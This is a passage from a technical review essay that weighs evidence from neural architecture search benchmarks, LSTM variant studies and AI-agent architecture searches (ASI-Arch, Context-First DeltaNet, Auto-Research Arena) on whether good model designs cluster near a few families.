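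The optimizers that people have adopted so far are much less radical. Moving from SGD to AdamW improved training by a roughly constant factor and gave no reason to abandon the transformer. But some optimizers can work better with particular architectures. Gundlach and colleagues note that Adam improves the training of transformers, whereas most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or RMSProp. Someone who changes only the architecture or only the optimizer may therefore miss a combination that a system revising both together could find.

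## What automated searches over fixed sets of designs found

Researchers have run many automated searches since about 2015, and the results can be used to test the cluster claim. Most searches ended close to known designs, but much of this is because people had chosen in advance which designs each search could reach.

### How a search works

Classical neural architecture search begins with a list of permitted operations and ways to connect them. A program builds a candidate from this list, trains it briefly, scores it on data held back from training and uses the score to pick the next candidate. After many rounds, the researchers train the best candidate in full and test it on fresh data.

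Methods differ mainly in how they pick the next candidate. Random search ignores earlier scores. Evolutionary search copies a good candidate and makes a small random change. Gradient-based methods such as DARTS run all the available operations at once and give each a share in the result. They adjust the shares by gradient descent, then keep the operation with the largest share at each place. Many methods also save computation through weight sharing, in which all candidates use one set of trained weights.

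In *NAS-Bench-201*, Dong and Yang (2020) trained every design in a set small enough to make this possible. Each design is a cell, a small network with four nodes. Every node feeds every later node, which makes 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 connections. Each connection has five options: a convolution over 3 × 3 patches of the image, a convolution over single points, an average over 3 × 3 patches, a skip connection, or nothing. That gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

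Everything else is the same in every design. The full network stacks 15 copies of the cell in three groups, with fixed blocks between them, and Dong and Yang trained every version with the same SGD settings for 200 passes through the images. Changing at most six operations turns any design into any other, and each design has 6 × 4 = 24 neighbors that differ from it in one operation.

Cells in NAS-Bench-201 have four nodes because a cell needs that many to contain a residual block, the hand-designed unit with a skip connection. On CIFAR-10, the network built from residual blocks reached 93.97% accuracy, and the best of all 15,625 designs reached 94.37%. Evolutionary search, the most successful of the ten search methods tested, averaged 93.92%, and random search averaged 93.70%. On two harder image collections, the best designs beat the residual network by 2.65 and 3.68 percentage points, while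 those found by evolutionary search beat it by an average of 0.98 and 1.91 points.

DARTS did far worse. Every run settled on the same cell, which consisted entirely of skip connections and scored 54.30%. Dong and Yang suspect that the method's settings were suited to a different set of designs. A search can therefore return the same design repeatedly for reasons unrelated to its quality.

Researchers still use such benchmarks. *From Regression to Inference* (2026) tests a new search method on NAS-Bench-201 and its predecessor NAS-Bench-101, which contains about 423,000 cells.

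### Two large studies of the LSTM

In *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (2015), Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever ran one of the earliest large searches, to find out whether any design was much better than the LSTM. Their program kept a list of the 100 best designs so far, starting with only the LSTM and the GRU. It repeatedly took a design from the list and altered it at random, for example by swapping an activation function, turning an addition into a multiplication or deleting a step.

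A new design first had to pass a memory test by reading five symbols and repeating them. It then had to reach 90% of the GRU's performance on each of three tasks in turn: arithmetic with numbers written as text, predicting artificial XML code, and predicting the words in a collection of English text. The program tried 10,000 designs, of which about 1,000 passed the memory test. It tried 230,000 combinations of design and training settings.

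The best designs resembled the GRU. One beat the LSTM on all three tasks but beat the GRU only slightly. The LSTM nearly caught up when its forget gate started at about 0.73 instead of the then usual 0.5. The higher starting value preserves more of the gradient without changing any operation or connection.

Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard LSTM design with eight variants, each with one change, on speech, handwriting and music. They tried each design with 200 random choices of training settings per task, for a total of 5,400 runs and about 15 years of processor time. None of the variants was significantly better than the standard design. Removing the forget gate or the function that limits the output made it significantly worse on all three tasks, while two simplifications made no significant difference. The step size accounted for over two thirds of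 the variation that the training settings caused.

The LSTM was thus close to the best among its near relatives. The transformer, which appeared two years later, went on to replace it in language modeling. The search by Jozefowicz and colleagues could not have found the transformer. Every design it could consider passed a fixed number of equal-length lists of numbers from one step to the next, so no series of edits could produce a layer that stores a key and a value for every token, as the transformer's attention layers do. Translation researchers had already described a form of attention in 2014.

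### How much search improved on random choice

Early papers on architecture search often compared their methods with a handful of random designs, sometimes with only one. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) gave random search the same set of possible designs as DARTS and a similar amount of computing. For text, they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words left to choose from at each step (lower is better). Random search with weight sharing reached 55.5, against a published 55.7 for DARTS. A second run of random search with a different random seed reached 56.5, so the difference between the methods is smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, random search had an average error of 2.85% and DARTS 2.76%. A human-designed LSTM with a richer output layer beat all the designs found by search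 on text, with a perplexity of 54.4.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image collections. Menus and training recipes differ between methods, so they compared each method with random designs from its own menu, trained in the same way:

relative improvement = 100 × (A_search − A_random) / A_random

Each comparison measured the average accuracy of eight designs that the search method found against the average accuracy of eight random designs. The search did worse than random selection in 13 of the 40 comparisons. The largest gain was 2.87% and the largest loss was 3.44%.

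The fixed sets left little room for a search to improve accuracy. When Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random designs from the DARTS set on CIFAR-10, the worst scored 96.18% and the best 97.56%, with a mean of 97.03% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points. If such scores follow a bell curve, keeping the best of eight random designs gains about 0.3 points over the average design, as much as many of the elaborate search methods gained on the same images. Better training recipes added more than three points.

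Differences this small are also hard to measure. Two training runs of the same 32 designs, differing only in their random numbers, produced rankings with a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.48. This means the runs agreed on which of two designs was better only about 74% of the time.

They then tested a deliberately poor set of operations, with large, inefficient convolutions in place of the usual ones. The scores fell by just 0.18 points. They concluded that the hand-designed structure around the operations probably accounts for most of the performance. That structure was the same in every candidate, so the searches were choosing among designs that people had already made good. A system confined to such a set of designs could change its design daily without getting much better or worse.

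### Whether good designs lie close together

Pope's view requires that designs close to a good one also tend to be good, and that only a few such regions of good designs exist. It is not enough for a set to contain many good designs.

Gopal, Sridhar and colleagues (2023), in *LISSNAS*, tested the first requirement on three fixed sets of designs and six datasets. They found that similar designs perform similarly, but that the effect fades quickly as the designs diverge. They started from a random design, made one random edit after another and measured how well the original design's accuracy predicted the edited design's accuracy. In every set of designs, the correlation fell steadily with the number of edits. After a third of the maximum number of edits it was below 0.3, so the original design's accuracy accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the edited design's accuracy.

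Hill climbing is a simple way to exploit this. It trains a design and all its neighbors, moves to the best of them, and stops when no neighbor is better. *Local Search is a Remarkably Strong Baseline for Neural Architecture Search* (2020) reports that hill climbing competed with leading evolutionary methods over thousands of trained designs, and clearly and consistently beat random search. This advantage qualifies the results on random search above. Using the scores of nearby designs helps when the designs in a set really differ in quality.

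Hill climbing can get stuck when good designs form many separate peaks. Some apparent peaks come from noise in the scores, because a design with lucky starting weights can score better than all its neighbors. In *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, White, Nolen and Savani (2020) found that the number of peaks dropped substantially as they reduced this noise. With the least noise, hill climbing outperformed many popular methods. Good designs in these sets are therefore more connected than noisy scores suggest.

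Gopal and colleagues describe good designs as scattered across each set in many pockets, rather than gathered in a single region. Earlier methods for narrowing a set dropped whichever operations did badly on average. This tends to leave one region and discards good designs elsewhere that use a dropped operation. Their own method picks the best designs from a random sample of at least 1,000, adds the neighbors of each, and repeats the process as long as average quality rises. It kept a higher proportion of good designs than the four earlier methods they tested it against. A program that predicts accuracy did most of the scoring, so the exact shape of the pockets is uncertain.

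Only one of these studies tried to count clusters directly. In *Lessons from the Clustering Analysis of a Search Space*, Traore, Camero and Zhu (2021) took 10,000 random designs from NAS-Bench-101 and described each by its connections, its operations and its accuracy after four different lengths of training. They compressed each description to two numbers and applied standard clustering methods. The fit kept improving as they allowed more clusters, and became satisfactory at 20 to 30.

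That is more than a handful, but Pope was counting something different. The sample included bad designs as well as good ones, and each design's description included its accuracy, so a cluster might contain only bad designs. The fit also improved with every added cluster, which suggests that the designs have no natural number of groups. When Traore and colleagues started an evolutionary search from the centers of 27 clusters instead of 27 random designs, average accuracy rose only from 92.38% to 92.41% for briefly trained networks and from 94.13% to 94.14% for fully trained ones. The second difference was not significant.

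How many clusters the designs form also depends on how we measure the distance between them. The designs in each fixed set share the same overall plan, so if we group them by what they compute, the whole set could be one cluster.

### Why different searches picked similar cells

Some searches that used very different methods produced cells of the same shape, which looks like good evidence for Pope's view. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, diagrammed the connections of five well-known cells found by automated searches. The cells tended to be about as wide and shallow as the searches allowed, meaning that most nodes took the cell's input directly rather than through a chain of other nodes.

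The searches favored wide, shallow cells because these train quickly and the searches scored candidates long before training had finished. Shu and colleagues randomly rewired the cells, trained the results and found that the wide, shallow versions learned fastest and most steadily. One of the deeper versions failed to train at all at a high learning rate. Changing the operations while keeping the connections barely affected training speed.

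They also worked out the effect mathematically for simplified cells without activation functions. If x is the input and W₁, W₂, … are the weight matrices, the nodes of the widest and the narrowest cell compute

widest: y_i = W_i x

narrowest: y_i = W_i W_{i−1} … W₁ x

In the narrow cell, a bound on how sharply the gradient can change as training adjusts W_i is larger by a factor of λ₁λ₂ … λ_{i−1}, where λ_j is the largest eigenvalue of W_j. If there are three earlier matrices, each with a largest eigenvalue of 2, the factor is 8, and training may need much smaller steps. The same kind of product makes gradients explode in deep networks.

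The advantage mostly disappeared by the end of training. For all but one of the popular cells, some random rewirings ended up more accurate than the original. Making all five cells as wide and shallow as possible reduced their error on CIFAR-100 but increased it on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. When Li and Talwalkar trained four cells from DARTS, the cell with the lowest error after 100 passes through the data had the highest after 600.

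In these searches, trainability led separate runs to the same region of designs, as Pope's argument would predict. This was partly because of how the researchers ran the searches, and the same sets contained equally good designs elsewhere. A self-optimizing system with a limited budget would also have to judge most of its ideas by short trials, so it might settle in a similar region whether or not the best designs were there.

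### Searches with more freedom

Three searches at Google allowed larger changes. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), So, Liang and Le ran an evolutionary search on English-to-German translation, with the transformer as its starting point. The winning design kept attention and the division into one part that reads the source text and another that writes the translation. It added convolutions, gated units and parallel branches, which people had already used in other networks. Only the combination was new, and it matched a large transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. Searches that began from random designs did worse.

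*Primer* (2021), by So and colleagues, describes a search at a lower level, in which the program could edit the basic operations in the code that defines a transformer language model. Most of the gain came from two changes. One squares the output of the activation function. The other adds a small convolution after the layer computes its queries, keys and values, so that attention compares short runs of tokens instead of single ones. A version with 1.9 billion weights needed about a third of the transformer's training computation to reach similar results. Although the gain was large, the design changed so little that it is still recognizably a transformer.

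*AutoML-Zero* (Real et al., 2020) went furthest in leaving ready-made parts off the menu. The search could use only basic mathematical operations on numbers, vectors and matrices, with no built-in layers or training method. Each candidate was a complete learning program with three parts, which set up the memory, made a prediction and learned from the result. Starting from empty programs, the search rediscovered linear models and then two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent. On small tasks made from CIFAR-10, it then found several techniques that people had developed over decades, such as normalizing the gradient and averaging the weights during training. When training examples were scarce, it found a way of adding noise that resembles a standard technique.

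AutoML-Zero provides the best support for Pope among these searches, because neural networks and gradient descent were not among the options it was given. That support is limited, because the tasks were small enough for simple programs to do well and matrix operations make neural networks easy to write. The search also never reached convolutions or attention, so it is weak evidence of where a search would go from today's designs. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) also calls its cost prohibitive.

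### How much of the clustering survives the objection

Jeong and colleagues measured how much a search's results depend on the options it is given. For each task, they had a language model design a network and then list possible replacements for its parts, and they ran ordinary searches over that list. Evolutionary search and random search each did best on three of six tasks, so the choice of search method hardly mattered.

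Results depended heavily on which set of designs was searched. On CIFARTile, a task that uses pictures assembled from four smaller ones, random search over the new set reached an error of 11.28% after 160 trials. Random search over einspace, a far wider set that people defined with grammar rules, had an error of 69.10% after 1,000 trials. On a task with text in different languages, the error was 0.46% with the new set and 12.99% with einspace. Different training procedures probably account for part of the gap, since the einspace figures come from an earlier study.

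A search can fail because a single option is missing. For a task about fluid flow, three language models proposed the same type of starting network, but the search improved only one of them. In one of the unsuccessful cases, all the options for the most important layer mixed information in the same way. The successful search included an option that worked differently and selected it.

Results like these confirm that a search limited to designs people chose in advance is weak evidence that self-optimizing systems will stay near a few designs. The LSTM studies are the clearest example. Thousands of trials found nothing much better than the LSTM, and shortly afterward a design outside the searched set became dominant.

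Some of the evidence for clustering still holds. Similar designs performed similarly within every set that Gopal and colleagues examined. The einspace results also suggest that good designs are rare in sets that include a wide range of designs, so a search with limited computing power has reason to start near one that works. The Evolved Transformer search did better from such a start for the same reason. This supports a weaker version of Pope's claim, in which searches stay near known designs because unfamiliar ones are hard to find, even if some of them are just as good.

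The chess task that Jeong and colleagues used comes closest to a fair comparison because the starting points were very different. One language model proposed a network with a separate branch for each type of piece, another proposed a transformer, and the third proposed a convolutional network. The menus preserved most of each network's overall plan, so the three could not have merged into one design. But the search added gates to the transformer and the convolutional network, which had none. The branched network already had a gate in every branch, and the search replaced those gates with a single one where the branches meet.

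## What AI agents find when they search for architectures

Several teams have used AI agents to search for architectures. These agents are language models that write code, run experiments and use the results to choose what to try next. An agent can write any program, so its search isn't limited to a human-written list of operations, but most agents have ended up near the design they started from. Good designs may lie close together, as Pope argued. The rules of the experiments may also have kept the searches close to the starting design, or the agents may tend to try familiar ideas.

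These experiments are better evidence of which designs a search arrives at than of how often a self-optimizing system would change its architecture. The agents redesign small, separate models, not themselves.

### The delta rule and its descendants

Many of these searches start from DeltaNet or one of its relatives. DeltaNet is a variant of linear attention, which in its plain form adds each new token's key k and value v to a memory matrix S:

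S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

Nothing ever leaves the memory, so values stored under similar keys pile up. The delta rule first checks what the memory already returns for the new key, and then stores only a correction:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β_t k_t (v_t − S_{t−1}ᵀk_t)ᵀ

The term S_{t−1}ᵀk_t is the value the memory currently returns for that key. The layer computes β_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token, and β_t determines how much of the error the layer corrects.

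Suppose a layer stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 4 under the similar key (0.6, 0.8). With plain addition, the memory becomes (7.4, 3.2), which returns 7.4 for the first key and 7 for the second. With the delta rule and β = 1, the memory already returns 3 for the second key, so the layer adds only the missing 1. The memory becomes (5.6, 0.8), which returns exactly 4 for the second key and 5.6, slightly more than the stored 5, for the first.

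The correction is also a step of gradient descent, with step size β_t. The error it reduces is half the squared difference between what the memory returns and what it should return, and the gradient of that error with respect to S is −k_t(v_t − Sᵀk_t)ᵀ. A DeltaNet layer therefore runs a learning rule while the model processes text, although people chose that rule in advance. An agent that modifies DeltaNet is redesigning a learning rule as well as an architecture.

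Researchers have built a family of such designs by changing what the memory forgets and how it takes in new content. AI agents designed the last one in the table. A channel is one row or column of the memory matrix.

| Design | How old content fades | How new content enters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | It doesn't | Plain addition |
| Mamba2, GLA | At a rate that depends on the current token | Plain addition |
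| DeltaNet | Only through corrections | Delta rule |
| Gated DeltaNet | One rate for each head | Delta rule |
| Kimi Delta Attention | One rate for each channel | Delta rule |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | One rate for each channel | Delta rule, with separate strengths for erasing and writing |
| Context-First DeltaNet | One rate for each channel | As above, but an added vector takes part of each correction first |

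Liu, An and colleagues (2026) note in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* that each of the human designs changes only one or two choices. All of them keep a memory of fixed size, so they are similar whether we count edits or compare what they compute. Human researchers were already exploring these similar designs in small steps before agents joined in.

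### ASI-Arch and its gated parallel paths

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that repeatedly proposes, trains and analyzes new versions of DeltaNet. In each cycle, a language model takes one of the ten best designs so far, reads about four others from the top 50 and writes the code for a new one. It also receives notes drawn from about 100 papers on linear attention. The system trains a 20-million-weight version of the design on a billion tokens, and a language model then writes up the lessons for later cycles. The language models in the main search were o3 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

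The search ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the system's other checks. The team retrained about 150 of these with 340 million weights and rated 105 as state of the art. At that size, all 105 beat Gated DeltaNet, by an average of 0.27 to 2.48 percentage points.

Five designs went on to be tested in models with 1.3 billion weights. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the best design scored 0.97 points higher than DeltaNet, and the other four scored 0.07 to 0.75 points higher. The human-designed Mamba2 beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. Differences this small may partly be chance. Gated DeltaNet beat DeltaNet by 0.94 points at 340 million weights but fell 0.58 points behind it at 1.3 billion.

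The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 1.4 to 2 times as much memory. Every model in the largest test trained on the same 15 billion tokens, so some of the gain may come from extra computation per token.

All five finalists send the text through several paths in parallel and use gates to mix the results. A typical design has one path that blends the last few tokens, another that blends a longer stretch, a delta-rule memory, and a path that copies the input. The best one, FusionGatedFIRNet, gives each path an independent gate between 0 and 1, so several paths can be fully open at once. Most of the other finalists use softmax, so giving one path more weight leaves less for the rest.

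Gates and convolutions also dominated the wider group of 105 designs. Neither was new, since LSTMs had gates in the 1990s and the starting DeltaNet already included short convolutions. Xu and colleagues had a language model extract more than 5,000 mentions of components from the descriptions of all the designs. The best designs relied on a few proven components and rarely used unusual ones, such as mechanisms borrowed from physics. The count of 105 also overstates the variety, because some of those designs are similar and share a name.

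Another language model classified where the ideas came from. It traced 51.7% to the human papers, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to neither, which the team counted as original. Among the 105 best designs, the original share fell to 6.6% and the share from experiments rose to 44.8%. The exact percentages are uncertain because a model made these judgments, but the system appears to mostly recombine known parts and learn from trying them.

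The system also turned what the best DeltaNet variants had in common into rules and applied them to three other recurrent architectures, each with 340 million weights. Average scores rose by 2.05 points for GLA, 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2, and the gap between the best and worst of the three shrank from 2.29 points to 0.59. Routing and gating thus seem to help across this family, but all three architectures keep a fixed-size memory, so the result doesn't extend to designs without one.

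### Context-First DeltaNet

Liu and colleagues started from a newer design, Gated DeltaNet-2, and used a team of 16 agents, all running on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received a profile of about 2,000 words on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering, streaming algorithms or computer caches. Each kept private notes and could read a shared record of all the agents' results.

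In each of 80 iterations, one agent proposed a design and two reviewers checked it. If it passed, another agent implemented it and the system trained a version with about 150 million weights. A formula determined whose turn it was, favoring agents with recent successes but still giving turns to those with fewer attempts. The run produced 63 trained designs, which the team scored by utility, the average improvement over Gated DeltaNet-2 in language modeling, common-sense questions and retrieval from long texts. The team scaled each improvement by how much that measure normally varies.

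The winner, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector m to each head's memory matrix. The matrix gives a different answer to each query, while the vector contributes the same amount to all of them. Together they predict the new token's value, and δ is the error of that prediction. The vector takes its correction first, and the matrix then learns from what remains:

m_t = m_{t−1} + (c/κ_t) δ_t

remaining error = (1 − c²b_t/κ_t) δ_t

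Here c is a learned weight, b_t is the average strength of erasing, and κ_t is a scaling factor close to 1. The design starts c² at 1/128 and keeps it below 1/8. The vector therefore removes less than 1% of each error at the start of training and never more than about a sixth. But it doesn't fade, so small corrections can build up over a long text. Adding the vector increases one head's memory from 16,384 numbers to 16,512.

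In models with 1.3 billion weights and the same training computation, this tiny edit reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 16.05 to 15.74 and raised accuracy on common-sense questions from 52.65% to 54.53%. Retrieval scores rose only from 66.86% to 67.29% on artificial texts and from 32.52% to 33.41% on real documents. Of the four designs compared, the new one had the best average in every category.

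The search score made the design look better than it was. In the simplest retrieval task, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the small version passed 98% of trials during the search. Those trials supplied the first token of the answer and corrected the model as it went along. When the model had to write the whole answer by itself, it succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 19% for Gated DeltaNet-2. The larger version succeeded 99.6% of the time, so the weakness may disappear with scale. But a system that redesigned itself according to such a score could make itself worse without detecting the decline.

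### How the rules kept searches nearby

Neither search could have abandoned its family of designs. ASI-Arch's instructions called for bold changes but required the new layer to keep the name DeltaNet, accept the same inputs and produce the same outputs. The instructions also forbade any computation that grows with the square of the text's length, which ruled out standard softmax attention. The system stopped any design that trained at less than half the baseline's speed. Liu and colleagues fixed the number of layers, their width and the feedforward blocks, and allowed at most 1.2 times the baseline's training time.

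ASI-Arch's scoring also pushed the search toward existing designs. A language model rated each design from 1 to 10 for simplicity, efficiency and novelty, and this rating made up a third of the design's score. The team set the scale by giving DeltaNet 5 points and Gated DeltaNet the full 10, so the standard for the top mark was a human-made design closely related to DeltaNet.

ASI-Arch also discarded any design whose training loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. A loss that low usually means that the model can see the words it should predict. The rule probably excluded few valid designs here, since the lowest loss among the 105 was only about 6% below the baseline, but it could exclude a real breakthrough. The search's small models used about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations in training. At that budget, the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted give a loss of about 4.7 for an LSTM and 4.1 for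 a transformer, which is 13% lower. If those curves held for this setup, a search that used this rule with an LSTM as its baseline would have discarded the transformer.

Searches for learning algorithms had similar limits. In *ASI-Evolve*, Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) used a successor to ASI-Arch to improve GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to one question against their average. They let the system redesign only how GRPO credits each answer and how it computes the resulting gradient. After 300 rounds, ten variants beat GRPO on a model with 4 billion weights, and three kept their advantage across all the tests on a model with 14 billion. These variants changed how GRPO compares answers or limits its updates but kept its general method.

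A rule about which results to keep can also keep a search near one design. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single agent spent about ten weeks trying to improve an unusual image network. The network used attention to compare channels, each of which maps where a certain feature appears in an image, whereas ordinary vision transformers compare positions. The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time, keeping each change that improved accuracy and reverting the rest.

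Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.67% to 96.59%, and the agent's first change brought 79.5% of that gain. The starting network had no feedforward layers, so the agent added them, as in an ordinary transformer. Progress slowed after 13 experiments, and only six of the next 29 helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points each.

Keeping only improvements makes the search a simple form of hill climbing. Suppose one change lowers accuracy by 0.3 points and another by 0.2, but together they raise it by one point. The agent would try each change alone, revert it, and never test the pair. It also couldn't return to an earlier version and develop it in another direction. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the agent's caution to this procedure.

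Liu and colleagues' procedure allowed such detours. One agent added the context vector, and two others refined it. A later revision corrected the matrix before the vector, which improved language modeling but weakened the other two scores. Another agent examined this tradeoff and, rather than discarding the revision, reversed the order of the corrections, which produced the winning design.

But hill climbing may not be a serious handicap in a short search. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared several search procedures in *Auto-Research Arena*, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra as the agents. A procedure that kept a single program and replaced it whenever the agent found a better one ranked second with both models. Heuresis, which preserves a diverse collection of programs, ranked last among the procedures that used language models. However, each search ran at most 100 experiments, and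 the ranking measured resource savings, not how much the designs changed. The single-program procedure also let the agent read about its failed attempts, which plain hill climbing ignores.

### What changes when the goal changes

Chen and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that the goal of a search affects what it finds. They adapted Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch*, a 2026 project in which an agent edits a small program that trains a language model to get the lowest possible loss in a fixed training time. They report that Karpathy's search found only two architectural changes beyond routine adjustments of settings.

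Chen and colleagues gave agents the same kind of program but nine different goals, such as fewer weights, less training data or less memory when generating text. A new design was allowed to be only slightly worse at predicting text than the original. The searches produced 32 findings, 20 of which counted as improvements when agents tested them, and the team sorted these into nine families of ideas. Much of that variety came from running many more searches, and the grouping is a matter of judgment, but different goals still led to clearly different designs.

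For example, agents that had to reduce the number of weights stored one block of layers and applied it eight times, with a separately learned strength at each depth. Their smallest model that met the requirements had 13.2 million weights instead of 50.3 million. A conventional search that could change only a list of settings got down to 26.4 million.

Agents that had to save memory moved even further from the standard design. The original program reserved 33,790 kilobytes of memory per request for keys and values, and one search reduced this to one kilobyte. At two bytes per number, that is enough for one attention head of width 128 to store two tokens. The resulting model therefore kept almost none of the record that distinguishes standard attention from linear attention, but it still predicted text almost as well as the original. A requirement to recall details from long texts would probably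 have ruled it out.

When Chen and colleagues substantially relaxed the quality requirement, the smallest model that the simple procedure found had 0.7 million weights instead of 18.9 million.

Pope allowed for separate clusters for different domains, but in these experiments the domain stayed the same and only the scarce resource changed. If each new constraint favors a different design, the number of clusters depends on how many constraints a self-optimizing system faces, and changes in the price of memory or computation could move the system from one design to another.

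### What the agents prefer

Agents working under the same rules also differ in how much they improve their designs. Liu and colleagues repeated their search without the profiles of different fields but kept the same model, tools, limits and number of iterations. Without the profiles, the best utility was 0.54 instead of 1.04, and the search found its best design at iteration 22 instead of 68.

Better designs were therefore available under these rules, but the agents without profiles did not reach them, which suggests that their habits limited them. But Liu and colleagues ran each version only once, so luck could explain some of the difference. Agents that lost their private notes between iterations reached 0.56 and agents that simply took turns reached 0.76, both also worse than the full team.

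The Dublin agent appears to have had similar habits. After a bold idea failed, it made several cautious proposals in a row, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It also kept returning to a small set of well-known papers. In a later phase on ImageNet, it improved accuracy by adopting a published form of attention that compresses its inputs. It then proposed five variations on that idea, all of which failed. In its notes, it repeatedly called for a switch to a different kind of operation, but its next proposal usually stayed close to the last success.

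The agent's instructions also influenced this behavior. Partway through the project, the team gave the agent access to research papers and allowed more changes to the network's code. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, but the average gain from each successful change did not rise, even excluding the large first one. Several conditions changed at once, so we can't tell which ones mattered. Safdar and Saadeldin base their division between the agent's habits and the procedure's effects on a single run, and they present it as a hypothesis.

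Training an agent on its results can make it favor the kinds of ideas it already proposes often. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models propose any change to a program that trains a small transformer, and an automated system wrote and tested the code. In one experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train the model Qwen3-30B to propose better ideas. At the start, 51 of its 128 proposals were versions of two simple ideas, either using a different form of normalization or averaging the weights from several points in training. After 68 rounds, those two ideas accounted for 119 of 128 proposals.

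The average reward rose, but the best reward did not. A failed program received no reward, and ideas the model had reasoned about at length failed more often, so simple ideas that reliably ran were the safest choice. Other models found much better designs for the same task, so this narrowing toward simple ideas can't mean that the best designs were all alike. A self-optimizing system that learned from its own successes could likewise settle on a few designs because they are easy to build.

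The Dublin agent did not always follow convention. It twice tested multiple attention heads, the usual choice, found that they worked worse in this network, and kept a single head. Researchers had published a similar result for a related design.

### Whether the designs themselves cluster

The best evidence that the clustering is real is that unfamiliar ideas usually failed when agents tried them. ASI-Arch compared each proposal with earlier ones and, when ideas became repetitive, switched to instructions to propose something fundamentally different, perhaps from physics or biology. Some of the resulting designs used such ideas, but they were seldom among the top 105.

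Si and colleagues found a similar pattern under looser rules. Ideas from GPT-5 that only changed existing settings had an average loss of 3.254, compared with 3.255 for the baseline. Ideas that required new code averaged 3.894, but GPT-5's best result, a loss of 3.170, came from one of them. Most large changes hurt and a few helped, as we would expect if good designs are rare.

That is weaker than showing they lie close together. A new design usually got one short trial, often with settings chosen for the old design, and coding mistakes could make a good idea look bad.

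In the same experiments, some searches stopped improving long before they ran out of good options. Si and colleagues ran ten rounds of search with three models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving early, while Claude Opus 4.5 continued to find better results. The original program took 35.9 minutes to reach a set level of quality, and the best one found took 19.7. By December 2025, human contributors to a public competition had reached the same level in 2.1 minutes, so the agents had not exhausted the possibilities. Part of that speed may come from faster code rather than a better architecture, and far more work had gone into the human record.

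On a second task, improving GRPO, search raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, about the same as the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course. The winning program dropped two components of GRPO and then tuned the settings carefully. This fits Pope's view that many advances simplify the training process, although GRPO is a learning algorithm rather than an architecture.

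Agents sometimes independently reached the same ideas as human researchers. Without access to the literature, Claude Opus 4.5 proposed mixing a few preceding tokens into each position before attention, much like a recently published component called the canon layer. This might mean that anyone who searches for good designs tends to find the same ones, or that a language model trained on human research tends to propose the same next step as human researchers.

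Chen and colleagues found that ideas from searches with different goals can work together. They gave an agent the collection of earlier findings and asked it to improve a model's quality instead of its efficiency. The agent selected and modified several findings, and the new model's training loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original model of the same size after the same amount of computation. This supports Pope's later argument that useful advances tend to combine with existing methods. It also suggests that some good designs belong to one connected region of the design space, even when searches with different goals discovered them.

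A direct test would start many agents from very different architectures, with no named baseline, and measure whether their designs became more alike. None of these studies did that. Xu and colleagues ran ASI-Arch twice more with a newer model and got similar best scores, but they compared only the scores, not the designs. Liu and colleagues mention two other systems, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design, that pool designs from agents searching independently. Comparing those designs before pooling them would come closer to a direct test.

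### Small trials and older models

The agents' results also depend on brief tests of small models, and the designs that score best in these tests don't always work best in larger models. Among ASI-Arch's 105 designs, the one with the highest test score at 20 million weights beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at that size but by only 1.28 at 340 million. The best design at 340 million had beaten Gated DeltaNet by only 0.43 points at 20 million.

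Longer training can reverse a result. Chen and colleagues took six programs that agents had selected after ten minutes of training and trained them for an hour. One that aimed to use less data reached a given quality in 30 minutes with 43% fewer tokens than the original program needed. The original overtook it after about 51 minutes and was ahead of all six by the end of the hour. This was partly because the agents had chosen learning-rate schedules suited to ten minutes of training, so their architectures were not necessarily worse. Similarly, when the Dublin agent moved to a harder set of images and a larger network, several training choices that had previously helped made its results worse.

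Larger trials might therefore lead agents to different designs, and so might better agents. The main ASI-Arch search used models from early 2025, and Si and colleagues tested models from later that year. In their experiments, only Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest Claude model they used, kept improving its results, so searches with weaker agents may understate how far a search can go. But a newer model alone did not prevent stagnation. Liu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra as the agent in all their searches, including the one that made no progress after iteration 22.

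## How far the architectures of deployed language models have moved

Agents tested their designs in small models and short trials. A company that trains a large model risks far more on its choice of architecture, so released models show which designs still work at scale. Nearly all the leading open models are still transformers or contain transformer layers, as Pope's view predicts. But developers have replaced most of the transformer's original parts since 2019, and in 2026 several added many new components, which fits Pope's account less well.

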